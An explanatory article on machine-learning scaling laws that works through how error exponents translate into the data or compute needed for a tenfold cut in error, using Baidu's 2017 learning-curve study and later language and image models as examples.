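# Measured error exponents and the compute needed for a tenfold cut in error

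## What is an error exponent, and how does it give a compute multiple?

In machine learning, an error exponent measures how quickly a system's error falls as developers train it with more data or computation. For many kinds of system, the error follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in data or computation cuts the error by the same proportion. The exponent determines that proportion, and therefore how many times more data or computation a given cut in error requires. For a tenfold cut, plausible exponents give multiples from a hundred to a hundred billion billion.

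A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Training means running examples through the model and slightly adjusting the parameters to bring the output closer to the correct one. These examples are the training data. An image classifier trains on labelled photographs, a speech recognizer on recordings with transcripts, and a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

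Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it at about six operations per parameter per token. Two are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the model produces its output. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes the other four. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

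Two common measures of how badly a model does are its error rate and its loss. The error rate is the share of cases the model gets wrong, and is called the task error when measured on a benchmark or a real task. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct output. If a language model gave the word that came next a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is 0.69; at 10% the loss is 2.3, and at 99% it is 0.01. Most work on language models reports loss rather than error rate because training reduces it directly and researchers can measure it very precisely.

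Engineers who care about rare failures count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. *Nines of Reliability*, part of AI Safety Book's online textbook, calculates values in between with the formula k = −log10(1 − p), where p is the success rate and k the number of nines. Going from 98% to 99% halves the failures and adds 0.30 of a nine, while going from 62% to 63% adds only 0.012. Where a single failure would be ruinous, each extra nine makes the system's expected lifespan ten times longer, so the number of nines is often a better guide than the percentage.

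### From the exponent to the multiple

Written out, the power law for compute is

error = A × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, b is the error exponent and A, the prefactor, is a constant that sets the height of the curve. Taking logarithms of both sides turns it into log(error) = log(A) − b × log(C). On a graph with two logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and b is its steepness. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−b) wherever on the line one starts. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, add the important qualification that an exponent describes one family of models over the interval in which someone fitted it. A different training method or a different kind of data can change the slope.

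To find the cost of a tenfold cut, suppose that compute C1 gives an error e, and that compute C2 would give e/10. Then:

- e = A × C1^(−b)
- e/10 = A × C2^(−b)
- Dividing the upper line by the lower gives 10 = (C2/C1)^b.
- Raising both sides to the power 1/b gives C2/C1 = 10^(1/b).

The ratio C2/C1 is the compute multiple. Replacing 10 with 2 in the same steps gives the multiple for halving the error, 2^(1/b). Neither multiple depends on A or e, so a tenfold cut takes the same multiple of compute from 50% error to 5% as from 1% to 0.1%, provided the line stays straight. A better training method that lowers A but leaves b unchanged reduces the compute needed for every target by the same factor, so the ratio between one nine and the next stays the same.

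The table applies the two formulas to a range of exponents. Its last column converts the multiple into years, using the recent growth rate of training compute for frontier language models. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, reports that this compute has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020.

| Exponent b | Error left after 10× compute | Compute to halve the error | Compute multiple (one nine) | Years at 5× a year |
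|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% | about 1,050,000× | 10^20 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 1,024× | 10^10 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 32× | 10^5 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10× | about 2,150 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4× | 100 | 3 |
| 1 | 10% | 2× | 10 | 1.4 |

The figures in years only give a sense of scale. Epoch AI also finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Training runs that grow fivefold a year therefore use a rising share of new chips, unless they last longer or get more out of each chip, and that cannot go on for decades.

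Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random samples, has an error exponent of 0.5 because its error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, use it as their benchmark, noting that one more decimal digit takes a hundred times as many samples and that computational scientists already find this hard to accept. They calculate that the same improvement in language models requires scaling up by a factor of ten billion at an exponent of 0.1 and 10^20 at 0.05, and conclude that scaling up cannot make such models reliable enough for science. A follow-up by Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, puts the typical range for language models at 0.05 to 0.10. Both papers use exponents for loss. Exponents can be higher for other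 kinds of system. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, measured error against training data in four fields and found exponents from 0.07 to 0.35, where theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

Real measurements show how much compute it takes to halve the loss at an exponent of 0.05. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on diminishing returns, takes the figure from a graph by Kaplan and colleagues, on which the loss drops from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. Their compute trend covers eight orders of magnitude, enough at that exponent to cut the loss by a factor of about 2.5. The figure of 10^20 for a tenfold cut extends the trend twelve orders of magnitude past the last data point, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to level off eventually.

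### A worked example

Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time after C = 10^25 training operations, and its error follows the power law A × C^(−b) with b = 0.1. Its error is 0.1, so A is 0.1 × (10^25)^0.1, or about 32. Reaching 99% success means cutting the error to 0.01. Solving 0.01 = 32 × C^(−0.1) gives C = 10^35, ten billion times the original compute. The system would still fail 7.9% of the time at 10^26 operations, about 5% at 10^28, and 3.2% at 10^30.

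For comparison, the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, estimated that runs of 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. The second nine in the example would need 500,000 times as many operations as that. With b = 0.3 and the same starting point, it would need about 2 × 10^28, a tenth of the forecast size. These results depend on the exponent and on the assumption that the method and the sort of data stay the same and that failures are not removed in any other way.

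That assumption is strong in practice. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, coined the phrase "march of nines" for a different pattern. According to an article from the publisher O'Reilly, each nine in this pattern takes about the same engineering effort as the last. Under a power law with b = 0.1, a third nine would take 10^45 operations, ten billion times as many as the second. Both patterns can hold, because engineers fix failures in many ways besides training a model for longer.

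### How sensitive the multiple is

The compute multiple for a tenfold cut in error is 10^(1/b), so a small change in b changes it greatly. At b = 0.09, the cut takes 1.3 × 10^11 times the compute; at b = 0.11, it takes 1.2 × 10^9 times, about a hundredfold less. But when compute increases a thousandfold, an error of 10% falls to 5.4% with b = 0.09 and to 4.7% with b = 0.11, a difference that a little measurement noise could hide in an experiment.

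A relative error of δ in the exponent b shifts the multiple by roughly δ/b orders of magnitude, so smaller exponents give multiples that are both larger and less certain. A 10% error changes the multiple by a factor of about 1.6 when b is 0.5, 10 when b is 0.1, and 100 when b is 0.05.

Errors of that size are common. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 members of a graduate course follow one written protocol, each on three of 18 datasets, and fit a power law with a floor to the results. Everyone used the same random seed, but the fitted exponent still varied by about 14% from person to person because the protocol left open details such as how to encode categories and fill in missing values. The models were older types, such as decision trees and linear regression, and their median exponent for data was near 0.5. At that exponent, a 14% error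 in either direction puts the multiple between 57 and 212, which a planner could tolerate. Ding's experiment does not establish whether exponents near 0.1 vary as much, but if they do, the multiple would range over a factor of about 700.

The measured exponent depends on how compute is counted. Kaplan and colleagues report an exponent of 0.057 for runs with a fixed batch size (the amount of data the model processes between adjustments). They also report 0.050 after correcting to the least compute that could have reached the same loss, and recommend that figure for predictions. This small difference in the exponent raises the compute multiple for a tenfold cut in error from 3.5 × 10^17 to 10^20, a nearly 300-fold increase.

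The choice of curve widens the range of estimates further. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) tested this on four published sets of language-model training runs. For each set, it fitted a standard formula, with a floor and separate terms for model size and data, then searched for other curves that matched the runs at least as well. When the rival curves were extended to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference arose because the usual fitting software had stopped short of the best available fit. But in a synthetic case, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 74.6-fold, so better software would not remove the problem. The worked example extrapolates much further, by a factor of ten billion. Older fits are also often hard to check, since *(Mis)Fitting*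 (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that many leave out details needed to reproduce them.

A multiple from a small exponent is therefore a rough estimate that could be off by one or two orders of magnitude, and using it even that way requires knowing three things about the exponent. The first is whether it was measured against training data. If so, it gives a data multiple, and the compute multiple is larger because developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset. The second is whether it is an exponent for loss, which describes the probabilities a model assigns. Coveney and Succi caution that loss is not the same as error. The third is whether noise in the data leaves a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because the formula applies only to the error above that floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, points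 out that a wrong guess at the floor also distorts the exponent.

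## What did Baidu measure across four domains in 2017?

In 2017, researchers at the Chinese internet company Baidu published the largest study of learning curves up to that time. A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Earlier experiments had mostly covered one application each. Hestness and colleagues tested whether learning curves for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition all follow power laws, and measured the exponents. These exponents relate error to data, so for an exponent b, a tenfold cut in error takes 10^(1/b) times as much data, not compute.

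### How the experiments worked

For each task, the team chose a leading model and a large dataset, and shuffled the data so that any part of it would resemble the whole. They then drew training subsets, or shards, each about twice as large as the one before (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They scored all the models for a task on the same validation set, which shared no examples with any shard, so that a change in test difficulty couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the training data.

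A model with too few parameters cannot fit a large shard, so the team searched for the best model at each shard size. They first removed most regularization, the techniques that discourage a model from memorizing its examples, because it would have obscured how large a model each shard needed. On the smallest shard they tried a grid of models with different numbers of layers and different widths, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For each larger shard they estimated how much bigger the model should be and trained a random selection of candidates around that estimate, in most cases varying the learning rate and batch size too. The learning curve connects the results of the best models at each size. The runs took about 50 years of GPU time in total, and the longest took six weeks.

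So much searching makes the curves hard to reproduce without a lot of compute. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) calls the power laws strikingly consistent, but notes that the study gives no low-compute way to find the model configurations that attain them. On the largest shards, even Baidu's search often fell short because models became harder to optimize or ran out of memory, and their errors landed above the power-law line. When the word and character models strayed from the trend, at 10% and 2% of the dataset, the team tuned them further, which usually closed much of the gap. This is a sensible way to debug a model, but it is a weaker test of the power law because the team searched further only when a point fell above the line.

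### The exponents and their data multiples

The translation experiment used German and English sentence pairs from a 2016 research competition, with about 130 million tokens in each language. The model was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order and carries information forward from earlier steps. It also had an attention mechanism to draw on the relevant source words. Baidu measured error as the share of output tokens the model got wrong.

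The team trained language models on the Billion Word Dataset. Word models predicted from a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words and trained on 0.1% to 40% of the text, while character models used 98 symbols and trained on 0.01% to 4%. The team tested both LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, and measured loss for the word and character models.

The image classifiers were ResNets, deep networks with shortcuts that let a signal skip layers. They sorted photographs from the standard ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes after training on one to 800 images per class. The speech data was 11,940 hours of recordings. Two very different models, Baidu's own Deep Speech 2 and one with an attention mechanism, transcribed it. The team measured their error by counting wrong characters.

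| Task | Model | Measure | Data exponent | Data multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Token error | 0.128 | 6.5 × 10^7 |
| Word prediction | LSTM | Loss | 0.066 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| Word prediction | Recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.070 | 1.9 × 10^14 |
| Character prediction | Recurrent highway network | Loss | 0.094 | 4.3 × 10^10 |
| Image classification | ResNet | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 1,700 |
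| Image classification | ResNet | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 110 |
| Image classification | ResNet | Loss | 0.350 | 720 |
| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2 | Character error | 0.299 | 2,200 |
| Speech recognition | Attention model | Character error | 0.296 | 2,400 |

Cutting top-1 error on ImageNet tenfold would take about 2.2 billion labelled images, compared with the dataset's 1.3 million. The same cut in speech recognition would take 26 million hours of transcribed recordings, or about 3,000 years of continuous sound. Translation would need 8 × 10^15 tokens of text with a matching translation, and word-level language models would need about 10^24 words.

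### Three regions of the learning curve

These figures assume that the line stays straight, and Hestness and colleagues expected it to be straight only in the middle. They divide a learning curve into three regions:

- In the **small data region**, the model has too few examples to do better than guessing, and the curve is nearly flat. On ImageNet this region extended to roughly 25 images per class. Models trained on fewer got about 99.9% of the validation images wrong, as a random choice among 1,000 classes would.
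- In the **power-law region**, every additional example helps the model with cases it has not seen, and error follows the straight line.
- In the **irreducible error region**, the curve flattens again towards a floor. Some of the remaining errors come from mislabelled examples, and others from inputs that do not contain enough information to settle the answer.

The team confirmed an error floor only on toy problems. None of the four real applications had reached one, so the study gives no estimate of how low their errors could go.

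None of the experiments followed the power-law region through a whole tenfold cut in error. On ImageNet the region ran from about 25 to 800 images per class, a 32-fold increase in data, which at an exponent of 0.309 cuts the error by a factor of 2.9. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), gives the prefactors needed to convert this to percentages. With its values for ImageNet, the fitted line falls from 66% top-1 error to 22%. For translation, even a thousandfold increase in data would cut the error only from 68% to 28%. The word models' loss fell by about a third over a 400-fold increase in data.

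The amount of extrapolation therefore differs greatly from task to task. For speech, a tenfold cut from the error at the start of the measured range requires extending the line by less than one order of magnitude, if the shards spanned three. The same cut requires extending it by nearly two orders of magnitude for top-1 error, about five for translation, and more than twelve for word-model loss.

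A tenfold cut in loss is probably out of reach for the word models. The follow-up paper gives the best loss of the time as 3.37 per word, so a tenfold cut would bring it to 0.34. The paper's goal is 2.48, chosen because it is close to estimated lower bounds for English. If those bounds are even roughly right, no amount of text would bring the loss down to 0.34, and the multiple of 10^15 only describes how shallow the curve is. The paper's own projections were for much smaller improvements, of 1.4 to 3.9 times. It found that cutting translation errors from 28% to 12% would take 750 times the data, and cutting top-1 errors from 19.4% to 5% would take 81 times.

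The power law may also not be the right curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, criticizes Baidu's study for not testing other formulas and concludes that power laws are so far only a good candidate. It also cites work in which a power law with a floor gave exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, larger than most of Baidu's. The criticism matters most for language, where the loss falls so little over the whole experiment that different curves are hard to tell apart.

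### One set of models, two error rates

The ImageNet results show that the exponent depends on how errors are counted. Top-1 error counts an answer as wrong unless the model's first choice is the correct class. Top-5 error counts it as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the model's five best guesses. A tenfold cut in error takes about 1,700 times the data by the top-1 measure and 110 times by the top-5 measure. The team calculated both from the same models and photographs, so this fifteenfold difference comes entirely from the scoring rule.

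With these two exponents, ten times the data leaves 49% of the top-1 errors but only 33% of the top-5 errors. Among the photographs where the model's first choice was wrong, the share where the correct class was also missing from its top five fell by about a third. The steeper top-5 curve would benefit a photo search that shows the user five suggestions, but not a machine that acts on its first choice.

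An exponent for "image recognition" is therefore incomplete without a definition of what counts as a mistake. The range of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues give for real applications leaves out their top-5 result of 0.488. They also caution against comparing the ImageNet loss exponent directly with the ones for classification error, because loss and error rates have different ranges. For the same reason, comparing the word models' 10^15 with the speech models' 2,200 doesn't show how much harder language is than speech, since the first is a multiple for reducing loss and the second is for reducing wrong characters.

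### What earlier theory had predicted

Most theorists had expected exponents of 0.5 or 1. An exponent of 0.5 arises, for example, when someone estimates a fair coin's probability of heads by counting heads in a series of tosses. The estimate is off by four percentage points on average after 100 tosses and by 0.4 after 10,000. Because random errors partly cancel, the average error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, as in Monte Carlo simulation. Hestness and colleagues include a proof of this result in their appendix.

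The exponent depends on what the learner is trying to find and how noisy its examples are. Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, derived four cases, using an approximation from statistical physics:

| Training examples | Learner | Predicted error after t examples |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Deterministic, one correct setting of the parameters | proportional to 1/t |
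| No noise | Deterministic, a whole region of correct settings | proportional to 1/t² |
| Noisy | Deterministic | proportional to 1/√t |
| Noisy | Stochastic (its answers are partly random) | a constant plus a term proportional to 1/t |

None of these comes close to 0.128 or 0.066. Hutter (2021) explains why in *Learning Curve Theory*. If a model has a fixed, finite number of parameters and plenty of data, more examples only make the estimates of those parameters more precise, as more tosses do for the coin. The exponent is then 0.5 when the measure is the size of the error, and 1 when the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best parameters, since squaring an error that shrinks as 1/√n gives 1/n. Hutter conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something left to learn.

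Hutter's toy model makes the idea concrete. A learner memorizes the label of every item it meets, and it fails only on items it has never seen. Suppose that an item's frequency falls with its rank r in proportion to r^(−(α+1)), as the frequencies of words in a language roughly do. The learner's error then follows a power law with exponent

b = α/(1 + α)

With α = 1, an item's frequency falls with the square of its rank and the exponent b is 0.5. The translation exponent of 0.128 would require an α of about 0.15, which gives a much longer tail of rare items. The learner keeps encountering new items however long it trains, so its error falls slowly. Small exponents can arise this way, but the model does not establish that Baidu's did, because its learner cannot generalize from one item to another.

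### Why a fixed-size model gave a steeper exponent

Theoretical results of this kind describe a model of fixed capacity, while Baidu's main curves switch to a different model for each shard. To test the theory on its own terms, the team trained two translation models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. They used classification error, as the theory does, and took the median over several random seeds. The results fit a power law with a plateau:

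error = A × D^(−b) + γ

Here D is the amount of training data and γ is the error that remains once the model has run out of capacity. The smaller model had an exponent of 0.360 and the larger one 0.300, and the fitted curves differed from the measurements by less than 0.6%. Both exponents are below 0.5. The team suggests that real language may violate the theory's assumptions about how the data are distributed, or that no setting of the model's parameters can represent translation correctly.

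When they instead took the best model at each data size, the exponent dropped to about 0.128. Choosing better models lowered the exponent because a fixed-size model's exponent applies only to the part of the error above its plateau, while the exponent for the best models applies to the whole error.

Suppose a fixed-size model gets 40% of tokens wrong, and that error consists of a 20% plateau plus a part that falls with more data at an exponent of 0.3. Ten times the data halves the part above the plateau, from 20 points to 10, so the total error falls from 40% to 30%. A power law with no plateau would produce the same fall with an exponent of 0.125.

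Each model size has its own curve, and larger models have lower plateaus. The best-fit curve runs along the underside of all these curves, touching each one where the plateau already accounts for much of that model's error. It is therefore shallower than the individual curves are at their start. If model size could vary smoothly, a best-fit exponent of 0.128 would imply that the plateau makes up about 60% of the error where the curves touch.

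The speech experiments also show larger models continuing to improve with more data after smaller ones stop. A version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. One with 87 million parameters stayed close to the best-fit line for much longer. These plateaus come from the size of the model rather than the data, so they are not the irreducible floor, although the two would look alike on a graph of one model's results.

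The best-fit exponent is the relevant one for estimating how much data a tenfold cut in error takes. Exponents of 0.30 or 0.36 would suggest between 600 and 2,200 times the data, but in the example above no amount of data would bring the error below 20%. The composite curve gives 65 million times the data.

### Architecture and optimizer moved only the prefactor

The most consequential finding was that a better model lowered the learning curve without making it steeper. In the character experiments, the team compared two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.0936. Adam, which adapts its step size for each parameter, gave 0.0954 and a loss about 5% lower at every data size. Because the exponent is so small, plain stochastic gradient descent would need about 1.7 times the data to match that 5% reduction.

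Changing the network's design also had little effect on the exponent. Word models with four LSTM layers did about 1.5% worse than models with two, a gap that 25% more data would close, but both improved at the same relative rate as the data grew. Recurrent highway networks, which process text quite differently, had nearly the same exponent. In speech, the exponents of Deep Speech 2 and the attention model differed by only 1%. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the better one to keep its lead on large ones, provided the small datasets were already in the power-law region.

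The evidence for this is thinner than the study's breadth suggests. Only word prediction and speech compared architectures, since all the image classifiers were ResNets and all the translation models were LSTMs. For the word models, the main text reports that the exponents agree to within 1%, at 0.0656, but the appendix lists 0.070 for the recurrent highway network, which changes the data multiple by a factor of seven. The study also included no Transformers, which today's language models use. Later results are mixed. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, found that conventional methods trained on the same table of data mostly share an exponent, while Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that loss fell more steeply with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs.

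## How much compute do Baidu's data exponents imply?

Baidu's 2017 exponents relate error to the amount of training data. Converting them into compute exponents requires knowing how much a model must grow with its training set, because a larger model uses more operations per example.

The model must grow because one of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity, as the smallest speech models did after a few hundred hours of audio. Hestness and colleagues recorded the size of the best model for each amount of data, and found that it also follows a power law:

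parameters = σ × D^p

Here D is the amount of training data, σ is a constant and p is the model-size exponent. On ImageNet p was 0.57, so ten times as many photographs required a model 3.7 times as large. The team expected p to lie between 0.5 and 1 for any task. Theoretical results on network capacity suggested the lower limit. The upper limit is common sense, since a model that grew faster than its training set would be no better than a stored copy of the data.

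### From a data exponent to a compute exponent

With p known, the conversion takes four steps:

- Training compute C is the number of examples D times the operations per example.
- Operations per example grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and therefore as D^p.
- So C grows as D^(1+p), and D grows as C^(1/(1+p)).
- Substituting this into error = A × D^(−b) gives an error that falls as C^(−b/(1+p)).

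The compute exponent is therefore b/(1+p), and the compute multiple is the data multiple raised to the power 1+p.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, the 2019 follow-up by Hestness and colleagues, tested the second step by counting operations during real training runs. In all five kinds of model, operations per example grew linearly with parameters once the model had more than 30 to 100 million parameters. For the language models, the counts come to six operations per parameter for each word or character, the same as the estimate Kaplan and colleagues later used for Transformers. A ResNet needs 1,111 operations per parameter for each photograph, because it applies the same parameters at many positions in the image. Constants like these scale the compute of every run by the same factor, so they cancel out of the multiple.

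The follow-up lists b and p for each task, and the last three columns below are calculated from them.

| Task and measure | Data exponent b | Model-size exponent p | Compute exponent b/(1+p) | Data multiple | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, top-1 error | 0.309 | 0.57 | 0.197 | 1,700 | 10^5.1 |
| Speech recognition, character error | 0.291 | 0.54 | 0.189 | 2,700 | 10^5.3 |
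| Translation, token error | 0.128 | 0.68 | 0.076 | 6.5 × 10^7 | 10^13 |
| Character prediction, loss | 0.092 | 0.89 | 0.049 | 7 × 10^10 | 10^20.5 |
| Word prediction, loss | 0.066 | 0.68 | 0.039 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 10^25 |

Baidu did not measure these compute exponents. The conversion assumes training makes one pass over the data. Any fixed number of passes would give the same multiple, but compute would grow more slowly than D^(1+p) if developers made fewer passes over larger datasets.

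Tasks differ more in the compute they need than in the data they need. Cutting ImageNet errors tenfold takes about 120,000 times the compute, which is 70 times the factor by which the data must grow. For translation, compute must grow by about 200,000 times the factor for data. The language tasks have smaller data exponents and also need their models to grow faster. The implied compute exponent for character models, 0.049, is very close to the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured directly, using a different architecture and different text.

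The model-size exponents are less certain than the data exponents. For speech, the team tried only a coarse range of model sizes and considered the size results less meaningful. For character models, the optimizer affected p more than b. Stochastic gradient descent gave a p of 0.78, while Adam gave 0.92. Adam also had a slightly higher b, but its compute multiple is still larger, at 10^20.1 against 10^19.0, because its best models grew faster as the data increased.

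The conversion also tends to overstate the multiples. At each data size, Baidu kept the model with the lowest error, regardless of how much compute its training took. A team with a fixed amount of compute and plenty of data might get a lower error by training a smaller model on more examples. The lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute is therefore on or below the converted curve. If both curves are straight on logarithmic axes, the lower one must be at least as steep to stay on or below the other as compute grows.

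### The projections of 2019

For their projections, Hestness and colleagues asked experts in each field for a desirable error rate, consulted studies of how low the error could go, and calculated the data and model size needed to reach the desired rate. The compute column below is the product of their growth factors for data and model size. Their training times are for a single pass over the data on one chip similar to Nvidia's V100.

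| Task | Error or loss at the time | Target | Data growth | Model growth | Compute growth | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 81× | 12× | 970× | 84 days |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 220× | 93 days |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 750× | 90× | 68,000× | 44 years |
| Character prediction | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971× | 456× | 440,000× | 9,600 years |
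| Word prediction | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100× | 23× | 2,300× | 84 years |

Bits and nats are both units of loss. A nat comes from using natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

The ImageNet row is easy to check by hand:

- Going from 19.4% to 5% means dividing the error by 19.4/5 = 3.88.
- The data must grow by 3.88^(1/0.309), or about 81 times.
- The model must grow by 81^0.57, or about 12 times.
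- Compute grows by 81 × 12, or about 970 times.

The training set would grow from 1.3 million photographs to just over 100 million, and the model from about 61 million parameters to 732 million. Together, these increases would add about 0.6 of a nine.

The growth figures in two of the other rows don't quite match their listed exponents. For speech, an exponent of 0.291 gives about 20 times the data rather than 33, and about 100 times the compute rather than 220. For character models, the listed exponent of 0.092 gives about 840-fold growth rather than 971-fold, which fits an exponent of 0.090.

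The training times assume that the chip has unlimited memory and reaches 80% of its peak speed. To see what a real system would need, the team worked through the word model. They first reduced the size of its last hidden layer, which made each training step about 12 times faster. They then modelled spreading the work over many chips, and estimated that one pass would take 7.2 days with 2,048 of them. But the model was too big for one chip's memory, and splitting it up would leave each chip waiting so much that it reached only 14.5% of its peak speed, instead of 80%.

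The two language targets are nearly equal when converted to the same units. The Billion Word text averages about 5.1 bytes per word, so 0.70 bits per character is about 2.5 nats per word. Both targets come from the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports that those experiments put the information in English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) applied a statistical method to the Billion Word text and estimated 3.46 bits per word, or 2.40 nats, just below the word target.

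At six operations per parameter per word or character, the word model would need about 10^22 operations to reach the shared goal, and the character model about 3 × 10^24. The main reason for the difference is that the word model started closer to the goal. Its 3.37 nats per word is equivalent to about 0.96 bits per character, compared with 1.30 for the character model.

### Language models reached the target by another route

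By 2026, language models had met the character target on news but not on fiction. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 models on text published in July 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. It measured loss as the size of a text after compression using the model's predictions, as a percentage of its original size. The target of 0.70 bits per character is about 8.75% on this measure, because English text takes roughly one byte (8 bits) per character. On news articles, 41 of the 80 models met the target. The best, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 7.46%, or 0.60 bits per character. It was also the best on fiction, but narrowly missed the target with 9.17%, or 0.73 bits.

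These scores are not strictly comparable with Baidu's. The articles are different, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) shows that loss per byte still depends partly on how a model splits text into tokens. A score of 0.69 therefore doesn't clearly meet the target of 0.70, but a score of 0.60 does.

Models were already close to the target in 2023. In *LLMZip*, Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) measured 0.71 bits per character for Meta's LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text, which had probably been in the model's training data, and about 0.84 on a newly released book.

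Developers have since trained models at the scale the character projection called for, and well beyond it. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly the projected amount. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), the training used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. That is 318 years on one chip, compared with the projected 9,600, because chips had become much faster. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a loss of 0.548 bits per byte on the Pile, a mixed collection that includes computer code as well as prose. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger successor with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active on each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. At four to five characters per token, that is roughly 40 to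 50 times the projected 3.4 trillion characters.

Meeting the target on news took much less than this. The smallest model to reach it in Tan and colleagues' tests was Google's Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the 146 billion that Baidu's researchers projected. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B came close, at 0.73 bits. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives its size as 1.23 billion parameters and its training data as up to 9 trillion tokens, so its training took up to 7 × 10^22 operations. That is about six times the projection for the word model and a fortieth of the one for the character model. The figure slightly understates the compute behind the model, because Meta also trained it on the outputs of larger Llama models.

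Llama 3.2 1B is far smaller than the model in either projection and was trained on far more text. Baidu's rule for model size ignored training compute, so, as expected, it was a poor guide to reaching the target with the least compute.

Longer context helped too. Baidu's character models saw at most 150 characters at a time. Scheibner and colleagues found that on ordinary web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, the longest context they measured. On scientific papers, Tan and colleagues found that the loss of three models was 0.10 to 0.14 bits per byte lower in the 16th to 32nd kilobytes of a document than in the second. That is up to a quarter of the distance from 1.30 to 0.70, and it comes from how much text the model reads at once rather than how much it trained on. Most of the successful models are Transformers, but RWKV7, a modern recurrent network with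 2.9 billion parameters, also succeeded on news text, so the change of architecture was not strictly necessary.

### Image classifiers have not reached theirs

In 2019, the ImageNet target looked like one of the easiest to reach, at 84 days on a single chip, but ordinary image classifiers still have about twice the target error rate. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a record accuracy of 89.3%, or 10.7% error, for linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained network and fit only one final layer to ImageNet.

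Within a year, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) ran the closest thing to a test of the projected route. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, they trained very large ResNets at Google and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest was four times as wide as the standard 152-layer ResNet, which implies nearly a billion parameters, more than the projection called for. Its training set, JFT-300M, held 300 million images, about 230 times as many as ImageNet. Baidu's curve predicts an error of 3.6% with that much data, but the model's actual error was 12.5%. A drop from 19.4% to 12.5% corresponds to a data exponent of about 0.08, compared with 0.31 for Baidu's curve.

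This comparison is rough because the extra images were labeled differently from ImageNet's. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) describes JFT's labels as noisy and drawn from 18,000 classes, whereas Baidu's curve is for adding photographs labeled with ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. Nobody has collected 100 million photographs labeled that way. The result does not refute the curve, but it shows that a developer who follows the curve using the data actually available can fall well short of the predicted improvement.

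Better model design has reduced error nearly as much as BiT's extra images did. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy, an error of 14%, for a Transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet's original 1.3 million photographs. On Baidu's curve, cutting the error from 19.4% to 14% would have taken nearly three times the data.

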